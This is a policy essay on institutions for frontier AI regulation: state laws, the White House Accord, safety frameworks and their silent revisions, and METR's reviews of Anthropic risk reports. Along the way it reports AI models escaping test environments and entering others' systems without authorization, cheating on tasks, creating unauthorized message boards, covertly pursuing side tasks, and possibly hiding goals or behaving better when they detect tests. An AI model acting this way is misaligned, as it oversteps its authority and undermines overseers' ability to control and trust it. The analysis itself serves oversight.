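# Institutions for frontier AI regulation: verifying commitments, enforcing reciprocity and resisting capture

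## The three tasks, and the rules and bodies that exist now

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, agreements and public institutions that governments and companies use to try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In California, New York and Illinois, the heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

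These laws address rare but very large dangers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

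So far, restraint in the AI industry has mostly consisted of promises. The Biden administration brokered voluntary safety commitments with leading companies in July and September 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Since then, most leading developers have published a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 build on this practice by requiring large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but the developers still decide most of what goes in it.

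Lawmakers rely on developers' promises because the developers control nearly everything an outsider would need to check them. Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but only the developer sees the unreleased versions, the training records and the logs of what a model does inside the company. Illinois, for example, requires developers to report when a model uses deceptive techniques to get round their controls, which an outsider would have almost no way of noticing. The developers also employ a large share of the few people who know how to draw out dangerous abilities that a model does not show when first asked. And they own or rent the chips. Thorough testing means running a model many thousands of times, and checking a claim about how a company trained it could mean repeating part of the training, which few public bodies can afford. As a result, as Business Standard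 put it in its account of the White House's 2026 agreement with the industry, the developer can end up as both the creator and the primary assessor of its technology.

### One promise, three tasks

Alder and Birch are two imaginary developers. Alder has a model that can give a novice real help in growing a dangerous virus. It has built a filter to block that help, and it promises to delay release until the filter passes a test in which specialists try 1,000 times to extract the help and succeed no more than five times. Birch has a similar model and has made the same promise.

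Verification means establishing, from evidence that Alder does not control, whether Alder is keeping its word. The evidence must show whether the filter Alder tested was the one it released, whether the specialists made 1,000 serious attempts, and whether Alder failed the test nine times before reporting a pass. A press release cannot establish any of this. Verification can cover compliance, adequacy or both. A compliance audit is an outside check of whether Alder followed its own framework, so the auditor asks whether Alder ran the test and waited. Alder could pass this audit with a test that no virologist would accept. An adequacy assessment is an outside judgment of whether the framework, even if Alder follows it, keeps risk acceptably low, so the assessor asks whether five successes in 1,000 is good enough for a product with millions of users.

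Reciprocity means keeping a restraint on condition that others keep it, with a response ready if they stop. Suppose the filter needs three more months. If Birch releases in the meantime, Alder loses customers and perhaps its lead, and the world gets the dangerous model anyway. If Birch waits too, Alder loses much less by waiting. Birch is in the same position. For the arrangement to last, each company must be able to see what the other is doing and respond to a breach, whether by releasing its own model or by complaining to a regulator who can act.

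Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's. Say a government body sets the pass mark. Some of its staff came from Alder and may go back, and its technical advice comes from Alder and Birch because nobody else has the data. Over two years the pass mark drifts from five successes to fifty. Nobody takes a bribe, and every step has an expert justification. Capture can also run towards strictness: the body might demand a test so expensive that only Alder and Birch can run it, which keeps a third company out of the market. (A regulator can go wrong without any help from industry too, by protecting its own budget, powers or reputation at the public's expense. That is bureaucratic self-interest, and the remedies are different.)

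None of these tasks does much good alone. Suppose excellent inspectors report that Alder released its model after 40 successes in 1,000, but there is no penalty. Alder apologises and sales continue. Bad publicity is a penalty of sorts, but Birch has also learned from the report that only Birch is still holding back. Good inspection with no response to violations can make a mutual promise break down faster.

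A large penalty deters little without evidence of a breach. Breaking the promise pays whenever the gain from early release exceeds *p* × *F*, where *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance that anyone proves the breach. If a three-month head start is worth $100 million and the fine is $500 million, the fine deters Alder's managers only if they think *p* is above one in five. If the only record of the test is Alder's own log, *p* is near zero, and doubling the fine changes very little.

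In the last case, the inspectors have full access and the statute carries heavy fines, but a captured body is in charge of both. It approves a pass mark of fifty and issues a certificate. This may be worse than having no regulator, because the public, Alder's insurers and Birch now have an official reason to believe the filter works.

### The rules in December 2026

Five sets of rules matter most to developers at present. Four are law and one is voluntary.

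| Rule | Main duty | Who checks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No outside audit; a state emergency office takes the reports and the Attorney General can sue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | No outside audit; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | In force from 1 January 2027 |
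| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours; undergo a yearly compliance audit | An auditor whom the developer hires; a state emergency agency and the Attorney General get a redacted report | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The AI Office of the European Commission | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |
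| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Four layers of internal and external control, all voluntary | An auditor whom each company picks | Signed 29 September 2026; auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

The three state laws have the same basic structure. California's came first, and Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie summarizes it as a duty on large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and post its framework. New York adds an office with power to make further rules, which the law firm Wiley identifies as a main feature in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could matter more than anything else in the statute, since it can tighten the duties without new legislation.

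Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit, as Levi and colleagues point out. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with demonstrated competence in frontier model safety every year, and must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

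The audit under the Illinois law is still a compliance audit. The developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards and the security of its unreleased models, but no clause fixes how low the risk has to be. An auditor working for Alder in 2028 would report whether Alder had "substantially complied" with its framework, and the law would accept a framework with a pass mark of fifty. The law does address the harm a model can do before anyone sells it, which a promise about release dates misses. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

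California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. One requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029, and a later executive order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The other creates a voluntary higher tier of government-approved bodies, called independent verification organizations. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

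The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and heavier duties for those with "systemic risk". By default, this class includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, can demand documents and run its own evaluations. A developer can show that it meets its duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter commits signatories to a framework much like the American ones and, with exceptions, to outside evaluators, who test models or examine a developer's safety practices. Meta publicly refused to sign the Code. Of everything in the table, the EU regime comes closest to an adequacy assessment, because developers have a duty to reduce the risk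 itself and a public authority can disagree with them about whether they have.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Several bills before Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would require audits or testing, but none has passed. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws like Illinois's, and a federal statute could preempt, or displace, them. Even without preemption, the Illinois law lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state agency finds that standard at least equivalent and it includes independent audits.

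### The White House Accord

The federal government has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of text and a page of signatures, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Mascellino, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), lists the accord's four layers. First, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks whether the controls work and sees that problems get fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator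 assesses the controls separately. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives everyone's reports.

The clause about hacking follows incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed in the months before the signing, in which models under test reached outside their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorization.

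This is a sensible way to run a careful company, but it has gaps for outsiders who want to know whether a company is careful. The Accord names no auditor and, as Business Standard noted, no testing method; the companies will meet among themselves to settle standards. The auditor's task is also narrow. In the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. The findings go to the board and need not be published or shown to the government. If Alder's auditor found 40 successes in 1,000, only Alder's directors would have to be told.

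The pact also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". It is a little unclear how strong the promise is. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026), notes that the pact says companies "should" adopt the four layers, while its closing lines describe the signatories as "committed to doing this". The closest thing to a sanction comes from outside the pact. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is already investigating AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. It would have an easy case against a company that advertised an audit it never commissioned, but probably not against one that commissioned a weak audit.

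The deadlines came later, on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies and announced that each would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and to "aim" for a first meeting of the board committee by the same day. Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor, so companies will tend to choose one they already work with. Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to independent evaluators before the Accord.

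Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the Accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei's reading is the better one. The Accord moved an administration that had distrusted outside evaluators to endorse them, and its December dates mean that journalists and legislators can ask the six companies on 1 January who their auditors are. But it does not bind companies that did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon.

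### The government testing bodies

Two public institutes do a good deal of the testing that governments rely on. The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, and study how well safeguards hold up. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It also began as an AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. Both institutes work by agreement with developers and depend on their goodwill for continued access. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model, fine it, or block a release.

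In June 2026, Trump ordered a further voluntary process through which the government could examine frontier models before their public release. Its rules are not public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in early August at which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed the arrangements with officials, and reports discontent among smaller labs. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. It may be right to keep the details of a test for weapons knowledge secret, but secrecy is much harder to defend for the rules themselves, because outsiders who cannot read them cannot tell what a model has passed, or whether the large companies at the meeting got easier rules than small ones will.

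## Writing commitments that an outsider can check

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has kept a promise, even when the promise is published in full. For example, in the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". It is hard to think of anything a company could do, short of closing the team, that would clearly break this commitment.

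An outsider can establish that a company broke a promise only if the text specifies whom it binds and for which models, what triggers it, what the company must then do and by when, what evidence the company must keep, who decides whether the trigger was met, and how the company may change the text. Alder's promise to hold back its virus-capable model until the filter passes a test has a clear trigger and required action. But it doesn't specify who decides whether the filter has passed, it requires no records, and Alder could rewrite it the week before release. Real companies' promises tend to have the same gaps, and most of the trouble so far has come from who decides whether the trigger was met and how the company may change the text.

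### If-then commitments

Companies usually write the trigger and the act as an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they are not. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through one example in detail. (Karnofsky helped to develop the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.) The example is triggered by a model that could coach a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, to a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably keep a determined person from getting that help. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that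 make up the trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to reach them. People who think such a model is decades away and people who expect it next year can both sign this commitment.

Testing the "if" condition is hard. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon. A laboratory version with a harmless pathogen is possible but slow and expensive. In 2024 most developers used much cheaper tests, such as sets of biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy test is probably not a dangerous adviser, but the company learns rather little if it passes.

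Simple tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability but not that it has one, so once a model succeeds at all of them, the company no longer knows whether the trigger was met. Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 and switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months and one large randomized trial later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Whoever drafts a commitment has to decide in advance who bears this uncertainty. If the trigger reads "if the model has the capability", a company in Anthropic's position doesn't have to do anything. If it reads "unless the company can show that the model lacks the capability", the company has to apply the full set of safeguards. The second wording is much safer but costs the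 company much more.

By 2024 three companies had adopted this form. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Anthropic tied its safeguards to AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Google DeepMind defined dangerous capability levels and listed possible safeguards, but did not at first commit to specific safeguards for each level, so its response would be decided case by case. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, other companies agreed to set their own thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below them. They also agreed to publish their frameworks, a promise that is among the easiest to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*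 (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not done so.

### Scoring companies against their own promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and scores 16 companies on whether public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed they had met each one. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

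A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92 percent on watermarking audio and images, but many earned the points because they made no audio or image models. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

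How often the scorers disagreed may be the most useful finding for a drafter. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 76 percent, even though they used the same public record and had only two possible answers. They differed largely because the wording was ambiguous. An enforcement agency would have the same problem, with a company's lawyers on the other side. The text was even unclear about which companies it bound. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leader could have signed without taking on any obligation. The version for the companies that joined in September covered models more powerful than the company's own current best.

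Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the promises themselves. They scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These are low marks against a demanding standard that the researchers call aspirational. The better comparison is with what rivals had already agreed to do: a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. (Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, the company they ranked third.)

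Much of the shortfall came from attaching phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to the most important actions, such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. It was often unclear who would make the final decision. The scores measure only whether a provision exists, not whether it is good or whether the company follows it. xAI, for instance, promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report.

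### Anthropic's policy and the pressure on its thresholds

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first and has the longest record of revision. In the first version, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced that general promise with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" while the company built the missing safeguards, but kept a narrower promise to pause training. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

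Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic split the old policy in two. A modest set of safeguards, mostly those already in place, became commitments that Anthropic will keep whatever its rivals do, and the harder ones became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also added a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy. For example, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say over the board, gained the power to approve outside reviewers. Others loosened it. For example, Anthropic must now share the unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, where earlier it had to share them with all staff with regular clearance.

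Karnofsky led the rewrite, and his 2026 post argues for it. The next thresholds in the old policy called for security good enough to stop state-backed thieves, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He therefore thought that declaring a model over the line would have badly damaged Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

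The public record is consistent with this account, but it doesn't show whether the judgments were reasonable. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

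In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and recalled Anthropic staff saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes and had hoped that such policies would lead to regulation, not to voluntary pauses. Both are probably right. The policy did contain a clause for loosening safeguards if rivals did not match them, but many readers reasonably read it as a promise to pause.

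Karnofsky's testimony about the pressure deserves weight because it is embarrassing to his own employer. His remedy, which is to make honest reporting easier by removing the penalty the company had set for itself, is less convincing. The pressure came from having the same people judge whether the trigger had been met and bear the consequences of pausing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)* finds this arrangement throughout the industry's voluntary commitments, where the laboratories define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. A drafter could keep the pause and give the judgement to someone outside the company, whose salary would not depend on the answer. That person would still face the same thin evidence, and the change would not answer Karnofsky's other objection, that a lone pause helps nobody if rivals carry on.

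Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which took cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He thinks it worked because the target was difficult but within reach. He concedes that nothing in version 3.0 forces the Risk Reports to be good, and he is relying on outsiders to compare them.

### Changing the text

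Most companies revise their frameworks, and they should, because the tests and the models change quickly. But readers often cannot tell what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. In the eight pairs where the company gave any account, the reader would not have learned this for 64 percent of 392 changes. The figure falls to 30 percent if a vague mention of the right topic counts as disclosure. xAI gave no account of any of its revisions.

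Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version read only "from historical rates", and the company announced that it had sharpened its definitions. Meta changed its framework without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that only matched the frontier. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds.

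Zhu also reports that companies failed to announce weakenings more often than strengthenings, 70 percent against 52 percent. This result is less reliable because the gap nearly disappears if vague mentions count as announcements. The exact percentages are also uncertain because versions of Anthropic's Claude did much of the coding and all of the cross-checks, with no second human coder. The quoted before-and-after texts are reliable and are enough to support the point.

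Neither California nor the EU closes this gap. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed. A company can meet both duties with a paragraph that only summarizes the themes of the changes. Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy, or redline, provides most of this information with almost no effort. Anthropic publishes one for most revisions, but it did not do so for its largest revision, version 3.0.

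An auditor who sees only the current text of a commitment will not notice if earlier versions were stricter. The rules for changing a commitment should therefore require the company to keep old versions public and, more importantly, prevent it from applying a new version to a model it is already testing.

### One document for the law and another for the company

When a law requires a developer to follow its published framework, it can be unclear which document the law covers. In December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy go into separate documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the Substack thezvi, concluded that Anthropic will make one submission for the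 law and a different one "for real" if it has to.

The evidence is mixed. Some promises became weaker when they moved from Anthropic's main policy to its compliance document. The old policy said that Anthropic expected its security audits to include independent checks of its threat modelling and testing by renowned outside experts. Zhu found that version 3.0 of the policy dropped this, and that the nearest surviving text, in the compliance document, says only that the company regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance document, so nobody can check its list of changes against them. However, Anthropic says that the compliance document covers cyberattacks, which the main policy no longer does, and that its thresholds have tended to follow the main policy's.

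Companies have an honest reason to keep two documents, since they will put more ambitious goals in a text that no prosecutor can use. However, California's Attorney General can probably enforce only the compliance document, and an Illinois auditor in 2028 will probably check only the document filed in Illinois. If staff use the other document to decide on releases, the company can pass an audit that reveals little about how it behaves. A legislator could require companies to file the document their staff actually work under or, more modestly, to publish every difference between the two.

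### Promises about process and promises about outcome

A company can promise a process, such as running a test every three months, or an outcome, such as keeping the risk of catastrophe low. Process promises are easier to check but further from what matters. Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy has good examples of the problems with each kind.

Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Anyone with the dates could have caught this, but the delay hardly mattered, and Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The same review reported that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. This could have made a dangerous model look safe,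 although Anthropic thought the risk small, and an outsider with only the dates and scores would have missed it. Anthropic's first policy also required tests to give warning before a sixfold scale-up of the model reached the danger threshold. This commitment was closer to the real goal, but Anthropic found that its methods could not make such predictions confidently, so nobody could tell whether the company had kept it.

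The practical compromise is to promise a measured result on a defined test, as Alder does with five successes in 1,000. The result is only a proxy, since a filter can stop 1,000 hired specialists and fail against a patient stranger. But unlike a promise to keep risk acceptable, it is a commitment that Alder can fail. Process promises support this commitment by requiring Alder to run the test on time and on the right model, and to keep the log.

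### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose Alder's framework reads: "Alder will rigorously test its most advanced models for biological risks and apply appropriate safeguards before deployment." Here is one way to rewrite it.

| Part | In the vague version | In a checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | "Alder", for its "most advanced models" | Alder and its affiliates, for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and every model derived from one |
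| Trigger | "biological risks" | Alder cannot show that the model scores below the median expert virologist on a named set of questions |
| Required act | "appropriate safeguards" | Nobody outside the test team uses the model until specialists have made 1,000 attempts to extract dangerous help and succeeded no more than five times |
| Deadline | "before deployment" | Before first use outside the test team, including use inside Alder; again every six months and after any change to the filter |
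| Evidence | None | A log of every attempt in every run, which Alder registers before the run starts, and a digital fingerprint of the model and filter |
| Who decides | Alder, by default | An outside evaluator whom Alder cannot dismiss during the test |
| Changes | At any time | A redline 30 days in advance; no change applies to a model already in testing |

The registration rule is meant to keep Alder from running the test repeatedly and reporting only the best result. Suppose the filter really lets through ten attempts in 1,000, twice what the promise allows. It would still have about a 7 percent chance of passing any one test by luck. If Alder could run the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass would be about even.

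Alder could still game the new version. It could hold unregistered rehearsals with the same specialists until the filter could block their tricks, and only then register a run. It could hire excellent virologists who know nothing about getting around a filter and give them five minutes per attempt. It could train a model with just under 10²⁶ operations and make up the difference with better data. It could also test the model on the question set without search tools, then sell it with search tools that raise its score.

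Each of these moves has a fix: fresh specialists for every registered run, a minimum time per attempt, a trigger that depends on ability as well as size, and tests with the same tools that customers get. But every fix makes the promise longer and the test more expensive, and Karnofsky's worry that people will meet only the letter of a rule they find unreasonable starts to apply. At some point it is better to stop adding clauses and let the evaluator fail any test that was not a serious attempt. That puts discretion back into the promise, but gives it to the evaluator, who can use it well only after seeing the logs, the specialists' instructions and the model itself.

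## Getting access to the evidence

Few outsiders see those things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, notes that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Beyond that, outsiders learn only what a company agrees to show them or its staff decide to tell them. Some of the organisations behind the proposal, including METR, already examine AI companies and would get more work if governments adopted it.

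### What anyone can see

A company's published report is the weakest evidence, because the company decides what to test and what to leave out. But companies publish a lot, and their documents don't always agree. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compared two documents about the model Claude Opus 4.6. In its risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 staff it surveyed believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, Anthropic had written that three of them first called this likely and two thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR suspected that the follow-up had pressured them.

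Anyone with both documents could have caught this. But nobody outside Anthropic could have known about the methodological problems in another experiment until Anthropic told METR privately. That experiment measured how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and its score was probably too high. Afterwards, METR was slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried about the other experiments.

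Testing the released model gives an outsider evidence that the company doesn't control. METR ran its own software tasks and caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous version, though the conditions differed. Tests like this can prove that a model has a bad habit or a dangerous ability. If hired virologists got past Alder's filter 40 times in 1,000 attempts, that would show the filter on sale was poor. But it wouldn't show whether Alder knew, or what Alder's own staff were using.

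The models a company uses internally can matter more than the ones it sells. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the acceleration is visible only if one counts the models Anthropic had not released.

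### Documents and interviews

METR has done much of the outside review of AI companies' internal evidence. In a 2025 pilot, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). It then reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports four times in 2026.

For the March 2026 review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions, so METR could vouch for things the public couldn't see. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version. METR thought that publishing them would have done Anthropic some harm without teaching the public much, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The private answers also changed METR's conclusions. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that reward a model for seeking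 power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 percent of them and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. After learning this and other details, METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, it was "uncertain" about part of Anthropic's argument, the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. This was partly because models can often tell that a test is artificial and may behave better when they do. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

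The May review was harsher on Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the claim on the evidence in the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since the release, including from its own tests. That is an honest way to reach the right answer, but evidence learned after a release can't help anyone decide whether to release the model.

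Anthropic revised both reports in response to these reviews. After the revision in March, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends reading the review of the original (METR, 2026). An auditing law could usefully require auditors to publish their reviews of both versions. If the public sees only the review of the final version, a company can send its auditor a weak draft, let the auditor find the flaws, and publish a corrected report that makes the company's own judgement look better than it was.

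The company picks which internal documents a reviewer sees. A reviewer can find bad reasoning in a file but will rarely notice that a file is missing. Interviews help because staff mention things nobody has thought to ask about. When METR investigated an incident at OpenAI in August 2026, several researchers said that the models had been making unauthorized message boards since at least May, well before the period METR was there to examine. Staff will probably be less forthcoming if a manager is listening. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

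### How much the reviewer takes on trust

METR called all of this work external review, but the amount it had to take on trust varied widely. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's August risk report using only Anthropic's internal version of it (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

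Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different section of the same report. For this review Anthropic had supplied a large amount of other private data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, in this case from the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that from her reading the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

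Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor's conclusion depends on trusting what the company says. A company could therefore get a very poor result even at the highest level.

- AAL-1 is the best of what auditors were doing in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers.
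- AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 takes still less for granted, and is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. It isn't feasible yet either.

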